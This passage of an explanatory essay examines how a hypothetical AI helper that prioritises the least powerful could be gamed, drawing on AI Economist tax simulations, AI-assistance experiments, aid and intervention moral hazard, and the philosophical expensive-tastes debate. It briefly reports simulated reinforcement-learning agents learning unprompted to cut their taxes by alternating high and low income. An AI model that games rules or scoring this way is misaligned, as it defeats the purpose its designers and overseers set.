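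The planner maximised equality multiplied by total production, so it was not a worst-off-first AI. It learned a tax schedule that scored 16 percent higher than one based on the Saez formula. Compared with no taxes, this schedule raised equality by 47 percent and reduced production by 11 percent. When Zheng and colleagues divided all income equally, the agents ended up almost perfectly equal but produced very little, as we would expect from the example of Ana and Ben.

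The agents also learned, without being taught, to lower their taxes by alternating between periods of high and low income. Zheng and colleagues observed this under both the learned taxes and the Saez taxes and attribute it to schedules with lower top rates. Suppose the tax is 50 percent on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10 percent on anything more. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in total, while someone who earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other pays 60. If the two rates were swapped, alternating would raise the total tax from 20 coins to 60.

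On average, the learned schedule had lower rates than the Saez schedule on income between about 160 and 510 coins but higher rates above 510, so describing it as having lower top rates is a simplification. Agents could still save tax by moving income into the lower-taxed range. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with one run of the most skilled agent, which shows that such behaviour can emerge but not how much revenue it cost overall.

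A worst-off-first AI can create the same incentive without taxing anyone. When Ben stayed at 4 and the helper had 10 units, Ana kept half of her first 10 units and all of the rest, which works like a tax with a high bottom rate and a top rate of zero. Suppose units last for one period and the helper gets 10 new units each period. If Ana builds 10 units in each of two periods, she ends each with 14, for a total of 28. If she puts the same effort into building 20 in the first period and none in the second, she ends the first with 24 and the second with 9, for a total of 33. She would therefore do best to work in bursts and be poor in between.

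Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people recruited online, who played for real money in a simplified version of the game that had no trading. The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality multiplied by production, and better on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. The games lasted five minutes, and players often blocked each other, which the simulated agents had not learned to do.

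Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, that learned taxes could fail when taxpayers changed slightly. They tested the taxes on simulated agents with different values of η, which sets how quickly extra coins lose their value to an agent. The planner in the second column trained with η at 0.23. Higher scores are better within each row.

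| Taxpayers' η | Original AI Economist | Saez formula | Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 628 | 597 | 646 |
| 0.19 | 515 | 487 | 514 |
| 0.23, as in training | 386 | 381 | 375 |
| 0.27 | 123 | 189 | 164 |

The original AI Economist held up well when agents valued extra coins more than they had in training. When they valued them slightly less, it did worse than the Saez formula and even worse than having no taxes, which scored 162. Zhao and colleagues' method trains the planner against taxpayers who choose the responses that lower its score most, as long as they lose little by doing so. This made the taxes more robust, though the Saez formula still did better in the hardest case. The original planner's failure after such a small change is worrying for a worst-off-first AI, because people who have just received help may well value another unit less than they did before.

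Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the AI Economist's results "suggestive rather than decisive". They depend on the chosen measure of welfare, and the simulated agents could respond only in ways the simulation allowed. In the grid world, for example, nobody could conceal income or pretend to be less skilled. Rawat also describes a later simulation with up to 10,000 households, where households again learned to avoid taxes. An alternative to simulation is to train a planner on records of past human behaviour, but Rawat notes that models built from such records break down when people expect to be modelled and act accordingly. Ana does this when she stays idle because she knows how the helper will respond.

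### Losing skill without a strategy

People can also fail to build power because help has removed the occasion to practise. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, two using fraction problems and one using reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

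| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved repeat | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the assistant solved significantly fewer problems without it. They also skipped more, though in the second experiment that difference could have been chance. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI help could have let weaker participants meet that requirement. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

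The participants had nothing to gain by looking weak. In the fraction experiments, Liu and colleagues told them their pay did not depend on their answers, and doing badly did not bring the assistant back. Some may have skipped problems to save effort, but a wish to attract help cannot explain the difference between the groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

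How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so the more motivated ones may have preferred hints, although the groups had done about equally well on the initial test. The sessions lasted around 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months of use.

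A worst-off-first AI could miss this loss for as long as it keeps helping. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power depends partly on what the AI itself will do, so a person who can get any answer from the AI counts as able to reach goals that depend on those answers. The person's measured power can therefore rise while their unaided skill declines. If the help then stops or moves to someone else, the person drops down the ranking and qualifies for more help, without having planned to.

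Records alone may not show whether someone stayed weak on purpose, but their response to a change in the rules might. If the helper credibly announced that help would no longer depend on weakness, a person who had been holding back would have a reason to start building power, while a person who had lost the habit of working through problems would need practice first. The two problems also need different remedies. Giving hints instead of answers might preserve people's skills, but Ana would still have a reason to stay idle as long as the helper went on levelling. A fixed payment would remove that reason, but someone who spent it on an assistant that did all their thinking could still lose the ability to manage without one.

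## Groups and leaders that profit from weakness

Ana chose to destroy or hide her own units and took the risk herself. In a family, an organisation or a country, however, one person can decide that another will be weak. Members can also move power among themselves so that one looks destitute while the group as a whole loses nothing.

### Moving resources within a group

Suppose Ana, her brother Carl and Ben each have 10 units, and the helper has 6 to give away. It follows leximin and measures each person separately. If nobody manoeuvres, each gets 2 units and ends with 12. Now suppose Ana gives Carl 6 of her units before the helper acts. (The figures in this example and those below are again illustrative.)

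| | Ana | Carl | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After Ana's gift to Carl | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| After the helper acts | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| After Carl gives 3 units back | 13 | 13 | 10 |

The helper spends everything on Ana. She and Carl each end up 1 unit better off than if they had done nothing, and Ben ends up 2 units worse off. Nobody has lied or destroyed anything, and an inspector would find all the helper's figures correct. Ana takes the main risk, because if Carl keeps all 16 units, she ends with 10 instead of 12.

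Heitzig and Potham's measure could still count some of the gift toward Ana's power, because it includes what she could get from Carl by asking. But it averages over all the goals Carl might have, so it would count the 6 units almost in full only if he would return them regardless of his own goals.

The same measure can underrate people who share honestly. Suppose Ana and Carl own a car that can reach eight places, but there is time for only one trip. Both want the car, so they toss a coin, which gives each a one-in-two chance of reaching any given place. With ζ = 2, the sum is 8 × (1/2)² = 2, so each has 1 bit of power. Ben has no car but can take a bus to any of three places, which gives him 1.58 bits, so the helper ranks both car owners below him. Yet if Ana and Carl agree on who goes, they can guarantee any one of 16 results (either person at any of the eight places), so they have 4 bits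 as a pair.

Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that a designer could define the collective power of any group by the goals its members can attain together, and base aggregate power on these group values. They don't develop the idea, and it would be hard to apply to every possible group. Twenty people can form more than a million groups, and the helper would need to predict how well the members of each group would cooperate.

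### Splitting and merging

Measuring each household's total is a simpler way to catch pooling, but people can then gain by changing what counts as a household. Suppose Ana and Carl's household has 20 units, and so does the one Ben shares with a flatmate. A helper that levels household totals and has 10 units to give will give 5 to each household. If Ana and Carl register as two households of 10, the helper gives each of them 5 and Ben's household nothing.

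The soft minimum has the same weakness if it counts households. With ξ = 1 and units again standing for outcomes, one more unit for a household of 20 reduces the sum by 1/20 − 1/21, or 0.0024. One more unit for a household of 10 reduces it by 0.0091. By splitting up, Ana and Carl make each unit of help for them count almost four times as much.

Dividing each household's total by its number of members would remove this incentive, since Ana and Carl average 10 either way. But it would give better-off people a reason to join poor households. If four people have 2 units each and Dora, who has 16, moves in, the average rises only from 2 to 4.8. The household still ranks far below Ben's, and Dora gets a fifth of the help if the helper gives every member the same amount. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids both problems because it counts people, regardless of how they are grouped.

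### Leaders who capture the help

Suppose a leader controls ten people with 10 units each and takes 40 percent of any help they receive. Ten outsiders also have 10 units each. The helper has 100 units to give and assesses people individually. It can foresee the leader's cut but can't prevent it, so it gives more to the leader's people, enough that all twenty people end up with equal amounts after the cut.

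| What the leader does | Help sent to each member | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with | Leader collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the members alone | 6.25 | 13.75 | 13.75 | 25 |
| Destroys 6 of each member's units | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The leader gains 15 units by destroying 60, and the other twenty people lose 75 between them. Under the earlier proof, Ana couldn't gain by destroying her own units when she received divisible help. That proof doesn't cover the members' case, because the leader bears none of the loss and ends well above the minimum. The leader could get the same result by keeping the members from building those 6 units in the first place, for example by keeping them out of school.

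The leader profits only by taking a cut of the help. If the helper gave the members something nobody could take from them, such as a vaccination or the ability to read, the leader would have no reason to keep them weak to attract help. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, but they have not analyzed this formally. They also leave for future research how one person's power can include influence over another's.

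### National income and aid thresholds

Governments may have a reason to make their whole country look poor. The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries, and eligibility depends partly on whether gross national income per person is below a threshold. *Does it pay to be poor?* (Kerner, Jerven and Beatty, 2017) tested whether governments under-report income to stay eligible. As with the Colombian welfare scores, a cluster of reported incomes just below the threshold would suggest manipulation.

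They examined both the World Bank's downloadable figures, which statisticians have revised heavily, and earlier versions from old printed issues of the *World Bank Atlas*, which had undergone much less revision. The *Atlas* figures showed a pattern consistent with under-reporting, but only among countries that depended on aid. The downloadable figures showed no such pattern.

The difference between aid-dependent and other countries is the most persuasive part of this evidence. Poor countries may have weaker statistics offices, but honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the threshold. The result held in a variety of statistical models, though it was somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries. It is also better evidence that under-reporting happened than of its size, since an odd pattern around the threshold does not show how much income any one government left out.

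Kerner and colleagues conclude that later revisions removed most and perhaps all of the bias. The revisions help researchers who use the data today, but a lender has to decide with the figures available at the time. An AI helper that acted on first reports would have the same problem.

### Rebellion and the hope of rescue

*The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), by the political scientist Kuperman, describes a case much more harmful than a ministry lowering a statistic, which does not in itself make anyone poorer. Under the Responsibility to Protect, an emerging norm, outside powers are supposed to protect people from genocide and ethnic cleansing, by force if necessary. Kuperman argues that most such violence is a state's disproportionate retaliation against a group after some of its members rebel. The hope of rescue makes rebellion seem less dangerous and more likely to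 succeed, so more groups rebel, but rescue usually comes too late to protect their civilians.

Kuperman compares this with insurance. Some owners park an insured car carelessly, and a few arrange for someone to steal it. Similarly, some leaders accept the risk of retaliation, while others provoke it because civilian deaths can lead foreign forces to intervene on their side.

To test the argument, Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen Bosnian Muslim leaders and at least a dozen Kosovo Albanian leaders, and checked their accounts against news reports from the time and interviews with political opponents. He wanted to see whether the leaders had failed to expect retaliation, had thought it would come anyway, or had expected to win alone. He found that none of these explained their decisions as well as the hope of intervention.

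Bosnia's Muslim leaders turned down one plan to keep the republic in Yugoslavia and another to divide it into ethnic cantons. They declared independence in March 1992 although they knew their forces were too weak to defend it. All the Muslim officials Kuperman interviewed said they had believed international recognition would bring protection. Most had expected the fighting to cost at least several thousand lives, mainly civilian. The war killed about 100,000 people, most of them Muslims, and ended with a territorial division similar to the one their leaders had rejected.

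Kosovo's Albanians suffered much worse discrimination but avoided violence for most of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began a full rebellion in 1998. Hashim Thaçi, one of its founders, later said, "We knew we were endangering civilian lives, too, a great number of lives." After NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, Serb and Yugoslav forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000. The rebels said they had no regrets, because Serbian rule had ended with less harm than they expected.

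In both cases, a few leaders decided how many deaths were acceptable, and most of the people who died had no part in that decision. The forces that killed them are still responsible for the killings. The leaders' goal had wide support in Bosnia, where Muslim and Croat voters overwhelmingly approved independence in a referendum, but they did not vote on whether to fight a losing war until help came.

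Kuperman has stronger evidence of what these leaders expected than of what they would have done otherwise. Most of the Bosnian leaders said that they would still have seceded if they had known how much harm it would do and how little it would achieve, but only after arming better and winning more support abroad. Kuperman infers that without the hope of intervention they might not have seceded at all, or would at least have prepared better first. Also, the group rebelled in both cases. Kuperman cites a count of 268 disadvantaged groups in 1995, only 22 of which were in violent rebellion. To find out how much the hope of rescue matters, researchers would have to compare groups like these 22 with the many that stayed peaceful.

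Bellamy and Williams (2012), in *On the limits of moral hazard*, dispute how far this theory can explain armed conflict and mass atrocities. One conflict they consider is Darfur, in western Sudan. Kuperman (2009), in *Darfur*, concludes that the hope of intervention made the rebellion there larger and longer, but does not completely rule out other explanations. According to African Arguments' blog post *R2P in Theory and Politics (3)* (2009), hope of intervention encouraged the rebels to hold out for more, while fear of it pushed the government to sign a deal it considered unfavourable.

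If both sides see the same threat, the government should offer more and the rebels should demand more. That would change the terms of a settlement without necessarily making war more likely. Kuperman replies that the two sides may misjudge the threat differently, or that a government may fight one group to deter others. Kosovo fits both views. Belgrade agreed to a ceasefire and troop withdrawal in October 1998 under threat of bombing. The KLA then reoccupied territory and resumed its attacks, and Belgrade went back to fighting.

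Some critics also object to the term "moral hazard", because it usually refers to behaviour that an insurer can't see, and a rebellion is public. But seeing who provoked a war doesn't make it easy to refuse help. NATO said in 1998 that it did not want to become the KLA's air force, but the next year it bombed Yugoslavia, which the KLA was fighting. NATO faced something like the Samaritan's dilemma, because refusing to help would have meant abandoning civilians already in danger.

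The broadest statistical test only partly supports Kuperman. In *Do Major-Power Interventions Encourage the Onset of Civil Conflict?*, Gibilisco and Montero (2022) studied the second half of the twentieth century and included countries that had no civil war. They used a model of how rebels and major powers anticipate one another to estimate what rebels expected and calculate what would have happened if the powers had changed their policies. Commitments to intervene less would have raised the risk of civil war worldwide, while commitments to intervene more would have had little effect. But in a summary for the JOP blog, they add that the risk would have risen if the United States alone had committed to intervening more.

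These results cover all major-power interventions, including those that protected governments. The Soviet Union, for example, claimed the right to suppress uprisings in other communist countries, and no member of its Warsaw Pact alliance had a civil war during the Cold War. People who expect that kind of intervention have a reason not to rebel. The finding about the United States is closer to Kuperman's cases, since the United States led the intervention in Kosovo. The evidence makes it credible that some leaders risked their own people's lives in the hope of rescue, but it doesn't support a general rule that intervention causes more wars.

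Theoretical models suggest that the type of intervention matters. Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, modelled an outside power that could deter atrocities but could also encourage rebellion. According to Auger, Chang and Sanders (2017), the model shows that intervention can reduce the human cost if the outside power is strong and neutral enough. In the model in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, by Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, making war less destructive for everyone makes conflict more likely. Kuperman (2007), in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, proposed delivering aid in ways that benefit rebels as little as possible, which resembles giving the members of a group something their leader cannot take.

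The analogy with an AI helper is loose because the Bosnian and Kosovan leaders wanted independence and military support, whereas a worst-off-first AI would offer power to the weakest individuals. A leader would have a similar reason to keep people weak only if their weakness gained them something the leader could use.

### Measuring people or groups

After Ana gave Carl 6 units, she had 4 and he had 16. Their household's average was 10 units per person both before and after the gift, so a helper that measured that average would have treated them the same as Ben, and the gift would have gained them nothing. But the average would also have stayed the same if Carl had taken the 6 units from Ana by force. The helper would then have missed her loss, whereas one that measured individuals would have noticed it and sent her all 6 units of help.

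Measuring inequality between groups also fails to stop the leader from profiting. Suppose the helper equalizes group totals and counts the leader's take as part of the group's total. If the leader destroys 6 of each member's units, the helper sends the group 80 units and the outsiders 20. Both groups then have 120 units, so the helper detects no inequality, even though each member has only 8.8 units and each outsider has 12. The leader collects 32 units, compared with 20 if the members had kept everything. Measuring individuals would leave each member with 10 units instead of 8.8, but the leader would collect 40.

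Measuring individuals therefore protects members better, provided the helper can get help to them without the leader taking much of it. However, it misses resources people share. In these examples, that error does less harm, because Ana and Carl's pooling left Ben with 2 fewer units and destroyed nothing, while the leader destroyed 60. A helper could measure both individuals and groups, but it would still need to know whether Ana could get her 6 units back from Carl whenever she wanted them.

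## Whether chosen weakness deserves help: the expensive-tastes debate

Even if the helper could tell that Ana weakened herself on purpose, it would still have to decide whether to help her, and no measurement can settle that. Philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1970s, mostly using examples of expensive tastes, which are preferences that make a person need more resources than others to be equally satisfied. Someone who acquires an expensive taste becomes harder to satisfy, much as Ana becomes weaker by destroying her options. In both cases, other people may object to providing the extra resources or help.

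### Claret and plovers' eggs

John Rawls's theory of justice, published in 1971, gives priority to the worst-off, but it measures how well off people are by their primary goods, not their satisfaction. Primary goods are things like rights, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever a person wants. In 1973 the economist Kenneth Arrow challenged this idea by imagining two people, one content with water and soy flour and the other desperate without old claret and plovers' eggs. With equal incomes they would have the same primary goods, though one would be satisfied and the other miserable. A society that equalized satisfaction would have to give the claret drinker more, which sounds absurd. But Arrow also mentioned people with haemophilia, who need costly treatment to be as safe as everyone else. A measure that leaves out the claret drinker's needs may leave out theirs too.

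*On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes the answer Rawls gave in 1982. Rawls argued that citizens help form their own preferences, so others can expect them to live within a fair share. In his view, demanding compensation for a taste treats people as passive carriers of desires, whereas primary goods rely on "a capacity to assume responsibility for our ends".

Cohen accepts this as an argument against equal satisfaction but finds it hard to reconcile with what Rawls wrote about effort. Rawls declined to reward effort because people's willingness to try depends partly on their talents and luck, and nobody can work out how much. So he gives people no reward for effort they are partly responsible for, yet makes them bear the full cost of tastes they are also only partly responsible for. An AI helper could easily repeat this inconsistency. When it levels two people, Ana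 keeps only half of what she builds, but she would bear the whole loss from anything she destroyed if the AI refused to make up for it.

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, starts with a father dividing his estate among several children, one of whom is blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. Making the children equally satisfied would require extra money for both. Dworkin then imagines Louis, who is as satisfied as everyone else until he deliberately cultivates an expensive taste because he thinks it will make his life better. Others would then have to pay to restore his satisfaction. Jude, by contrast, wants so little that equal satisfaction has left him with much less than other people, but he then develops a wish to see bullfights in Spain. Dworkin thinks Jude can fairly ask for more, but only up to an equal share of resources. Both men chose their new tastes, so their claims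 differ because of what each already had. Dworkin concludes that we need an idea of a fair share before we can judge such claims, and that we cannot derive it from satisfaction.

Louis doesn't want other people's money, and acquiring an expensive taste would be a poor way to get it. Suppose Ana and Ben share 30 units, each unit brings either of them one unit of satisfaction, and a helper keeps them equally satisfied at 15. (This example and those below are also illustrative.) If Ana acquires a taste that doubles what she needs, the helper gives her 20 units and Ben 10, so she has 5 more units than before, but both of their satisfaction levels fall to 10. Among a thousand people who each started at 15, the same taste would lower everyone's satisfaction only to 14.985. Kaplow (2020), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, argues along these lines that compensation would not lead people to seek out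 expensive tastes, but might make them less careful about acquiring them by accident.

Dworkin's alternative was to equalize resources. People's shares should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", as the book review *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) reports. People may end up with more because they chose to save or do better-paid work, but not because they were born more able. To set the compensation for disabilities, Dworkin imagines people buying insurance when they know their ambitions but not whether they will be disabled. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* raises the question of why they could insure against blindness but not against a taste for plovers' eggs. Dworkin answers that people normally identify with their tastes, which help determine what they want resources for. He makes an exception for cravings people wish they did not have, which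 can count as handicaps.

### Choice and luck

Richard Arneson replied in 1989 that Dworkin had rejected satisfaction as the measure of equality too soon. He proposed equal opportunity for welfare, where welfare means the satisfaction of preferences. On reaching adulthood, everyone should be able to choose among possible lives, and each person's options should offer the same expected welfare. On this view, Louis has no claim to extra help, because he had that opportunity and used it to become harder to please. Someone whose upbringing left them with an expensive taste may have a claim, because they may never have had an equal opportunity.

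Cohen also makes choice decisive but rejects welfare as the only thing to equalize. He describes a man whose legs are paralysed and whose arms work well but hurt badly after he moves them. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair even if he were as cheerful as Dickens's Tiny Tim. They would also give him medicine for the pain, although he lacks no ability to move his arms. Cohen therefore proposes equal access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare, and would remove any disadvantage that does not reflect a person's own choices.

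Under this principle, a kidney patient who needs dialysis has a claim to extra resources, but a shopper has no such claim if they buy from Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because they can't be bothered to walk to a street market. Cohen calls it exploitative to make other people pay for waste that the shopper could easily avoid.

In 2004 Cohen went further and argued that people can deserve compensation even for expensive tastes they developed willingly. People often develop a taste because they judge its object worthwhile, and the object's high price may simply be bad luck. Dworkin replied that if a taste's high price counts as bad luck, almost any shortfall in satisfaction will count too, and the theory becomes the plain equality of welfare that Cohen had rejected. The reply has some force, because prices depend on what everyone else wants, which nobody chooses.

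Rawls, Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen disagree about people who did not choose their expensive tastes or did not choose the price of satisfying them. None of their theories gives Ana a claim to have her options replaced if she destroys them to attract help, because she had those options and gave them up knowing what would follow.

A helper could put this into practice by treating Ana as if she still had whatever she destroyed. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben each started with 10 units, Ana destroyed 6 of hers, and the helper had 10 to give. The helper would now give each of them 5 instead of bringing both up to 12. Ben would end with 15 units and Ana with 9, which is 6 fewer than if she had destroyed nothing.

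### The surfers off Malibu

A preference for free time raises the same problem as a taste for claret. The economist Richard Musgrave pointed out in 1974 that a maximin rule applied to income favours people with a strong preference for leisure. If two people could earn the same amount, the one who chooses to earn less pays less tax and may receive more support. Musgrave's examples were recluses, saints and non-consulting scholars.

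Rawls responded by suggesting that leisure should count as a primary good. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (Rawls, 1988) counts people who are unwilling to work as having a standard working day of extra leisure, and treats that leisure as equal to the primary goods of the least advantaged, so they have already had their share. Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves" and have no right to public funds.

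In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*, Van Parijs (1991) defends paying surfers an unconditional income. He compares Crazy, who loves money, with Lazy, who loves leisure. According to BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, he thinks treating leisure as a primary good is unfair, because a liberal theory should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. He argues that everyone has a claim to an equal share of resources that nobody now alive created, such as land. If Crazy uses Lazy's share as well as her own, she owes Lazy the value of that share.

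Suppose Crazy and Lazy could each earn 40 units by working. Crazy works and Lazy surfs. Of Crazy's 40 units, 10 come from land to which they have equal claims.

| Rule | Crazy's income | Lazy's income |
|---|---|---|
| Equalize income | 20 | 20 |
| Count leisure, as Rawls suggests | 40 | 0 |
| Share only the value of the land | 35 | 5 |

Van Parijs also counts jobs as resources when there are too few of them, which would raise Lazy's payment. But Lazy's claim is no larger than anyone else's, and getting weaker would not increase it. So Van Parijs's argument supports giving everyone the same help regardless of their choices, but not giving more to people who choose to have less.

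Even this modest claim has critics. Donselaar, in *In Company of the Funny Sunny Surfer off Malibu*, separates several reasons for paying the surfer. One is that other people use his share of productive resources or spoil the natural beauty he enjoys. Another is that he contributes something to society, perhaps just by obeying the law. The weakest is that we should tolerate paying him, though he doesn't deserve the money, because the policy does good in other ways. Allègre, in *Should Surfers Own the Fruits of Paradise?*, argues that an equal share of external resources gives people a right to use them, not a right to the proceeds. Lazy could then farm his half of the land but couldn't live on what Crazy grows there. Van Parijs also supports a strong work ethos, and Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, examines how that fits with feeding people who don't want to work.

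For a surfer who could easily find work, Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, unlike a measure of income, would give much the same result as Rawls's proposal. Their formula counts what people could attain if they wanted it, including things they could buy after getting a job. Suppose one time step is a month, γ is 0.99, ζ is 2 and a job would bring 16 outcomes within reach. A surfer who needs six months to earn them has only 0.17 bits less power than someone who can already attain them all. A surfer who first needs four years of training has 1.39 bits less. The helper would therefore rate a skilled surfer as fairly powerful, but not one who had never trained for anything. The skilled surfer would get that rating only if the helper expected him to take a job when he had a goal that required one.

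### How expensive tastes can return in a measure of power

A measure that sums over all possible goals avoids Arrow's problem, because a person's actual tastes do not enter it. Suppose Ana has four possible goals, and her chances of attaining them, after any discount for delay, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. With ζ = 2, her power is

log₂(3 × 0.9² + 0.1²) = log₂ 2.44 ≈ 1.29 bits.

If she stops caring about the first three goals and wants the fourth instead, she will probably be less satisfied, but her measured power will stay the same. So Louis would not get anything more from this helper by learning to love claret.

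The drawback of this protection is that trivial goals count as much as important ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a possible middle way: the AI system could learn what people seem to want. It would then replace the sum over possible goals with an expected value, using weights that add up to 1 and represent its current beliefs about the person's goals. Depending on how quickly it learned and unlearned these weights, it could behave more like a system that empowers people in general or more like an assistant that helps them get what they want now.

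This brings Arrow's problem back. With equal weights of one quarter, Ana's power becomes

log₂(2.44/4) = log₂ 0.61 ≈ −0.71 bits.

The number is negative because an average of chances can't exceed 1. If all the weight moves to the fourth goal, her power becomes log₂ 0.01, or −6.64 bits, even though she can still do everything she could before.

Suppose Ben has a 0.5 chance of attaining each of his four goals. His power is then log₂ 0.25, or −2 bits, however the helper weights them. With equal weights, Ana is stronger than Ben, so a worst-off-first helper serves him. Once the helper puts more than 70 percent of the weight on Ana's hard-to-attain fourth goal, she ranks below him. One observation could be enough to cause this. Suppose the helper starts with equal weights and assumes that Ana works toward her real goal 90 percent of the time and otherwise toward one of the other three at random.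 After seeing her work toward the fourth goal once, it puts 90 percent of the weight there and measures her power at −3.47 bits.

If Ana is pretending, the help may be of little use to her, as when she feigned incompetence. Someone who pretends to love opera may get opera tickets, and gains only by selling them.

People who want something nearly impossible cause a more serious problem, even if they are sincere. Heitzig and Potham note that their measure of capability always lies between 0 and 1, which prevents "utility monsters", imaginary people who could claim everything because their capacity for satisfaction is unlimited. Their original formula also keeps individual power from falling below zero, but weighting goals removes that lower limit. Someone who cares only about a goal they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of achieving would then have a measured power of about −19.9 bits. A worst-off-first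 AI would put this person ahead of almost everyone else for as long as it could raise that chance even slightly.

People who have learned to want little would suffer the opposite error. Suppose Carl can attain one goal with a chance of 0.9 and three others with a chance of 0.1 each. With equal weights, his power is −2.25 bits. If years of having few options have led him to want only the first goal, and the weights reflect this, his power rises to −0.30 bits. That is higher than Ana's power with equal weights, although she can attain three of her four goals as easily as Carl can attain his one. Tiny Tim could lose his wheelchair in the same way because he is cheerful.

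Heitzig and Potham warn that even a list of all possible goals, used without learned weights, is open to manipulation, because it may divide some goals more finely than others. Suppose a list treats twenty vintages of claret as twenty goals and bread as one. A person who can afford claret will then look much more powerful, and everyone else will look weaker by comparison. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms at least ensures that adding a goal someone can't attain leaves that person's own measured power unchanged. A weighted average violates that axiom. If Ana gets a fifth goal she can't attain and all five have equal weight, her power falls from −0.71 to −1.03 bits.

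A measure of power also overlooks Cohen's man with the painful arms. He can move them whenever he likes, so the formula gives him full credit for every goal he would endure the pain to reach. Medicine would then add nothing to his measured power. If he often decides that the pain isn't worth it, the helper may wrongly conclude that he can't move them.

### The case against asking who is to blame

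Basing help on power instead of satisfaction largely avoids the expensive-tastes problem, but it leaves open whether to help people who choose to be weak. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) attacks the view that this should depend on choice. She calls the view luck egalitarianism because it would compensate people for bad luck but make them bear the results of their own decisions.

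Anderson's best-known example is an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. Under the strictest version of the theory, which the philosopher Eric Rakowski defends, the driver has no claim to medical care, even while on a respirator. If the driver survives but goes blind, a post office could justly refuse entry to the driver's guide dog while admitting the dogs of people born blind. Anderson says the theory can also leave people without help when they made good choices, such as parents who look after children instead of earning a wage.

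Anderson credits the political theorist Amy Gutmann with the reply that some outcomes are so terrible that nobody deserves them, not even reckless people. Anderson agrees but thinks this leads away from luck egalitarianism. If society owes a negligent driver medical care but owes nothing for the greater grief of losing a son in the same crash, it must be guaranteeing particular goods rather than compensating for bad luck in general. She proposes that society guarantee everyone the goods they need to live as equals, however they came to lack them. People would be responsible for everything else.

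Arneson answered Anderson in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000). He favours treating responsibility as a matter of degree. Helping people matters more the worse off they are, and somewhat less if they are responsible for their situation. This would be easy to add to the soft minimum by giving each person's term a weight *w*:

w × 2^(−ξI) = 2^(−ξ(I + log₂(1/w)/ξ)).

A weight of one half therefore has the same effect as treating the person as 1/ξ bits more powerful. With ξ = 1, that is one bit, enough to cancel the extra priority a person would gain by destroying half of their options. With ξ = 20, roughly the setting that protects one person's last choice against gains for a million others, it is only 0.05 bits, and offsetting a one-bit loss would take a weight of about one in a million. So a moderate discount for responsibility would hardly affect an almost strictly worst-off-first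 AI.

Jonathan Wolff raised a different objection in 1998. Under luck egalitarianism, a person who can't find work when jobs are plentiful has to convince officials that the problem is a lack of talent, not effort, to get help. Wolff thinks such a shameful revelation undermines self-respect even if the officials believe it. Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, replies that people feel shame only about lacking something they think they need to have value as a person. In an ideal egalitarian society, nobody would think they needed marketable talents to have value, so admitting to having few of them would not be shameful.

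Firth limits this reply to natural talents and to an ideal society, so Wolff's objection remains largely intact for any society we are likely to live in. Wolff later considered gentler tests, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling. A helper that quietly inferred people's abilities might spare them the interview. But Anderson denies that secrecy solves the problem. She imagines a State Equality Board whose letters tell people they qualify for money because they are untalented or ugly, and argues that this reason for paying them would be insulting even if the board never sent the letters. A worst-off-first AI gives people priority because they are weaker than others, so her objection might apply even if the AI never asked about anyone's choices.

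Responsibility is also hard to judge. Some people are to blame for being hard to satisfy and others are just unlucky, but Cohen admits that a great many cases in between are unclear, such as grumpy people. Anderson mentions a soldier who starts smoking in the army and later gets lung cancer. To decide whether he deserves treatment, officials would have to judge how strongly he should have resisted the stress of combat, his peers and advertising. The economist John Roemer has proposed a statistical way to separate effort from circumstance. It avoids some of these personal judgments, but someone still has to decide what counts as a circumstance.

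If a fire destroyed Ana's 6 units but the helper blames her, she ends with 9 instead of 12. If she burned them herself but the helper excuses her, Ben ends with 12 instead of 15. Either mistake takes 3 units from someone, but wrongly blaming Ana takes them from the person who has less. Anyone who thinks the worst-off should come first therefore has a reason to excuse Ana unless the evidence against her is strong.

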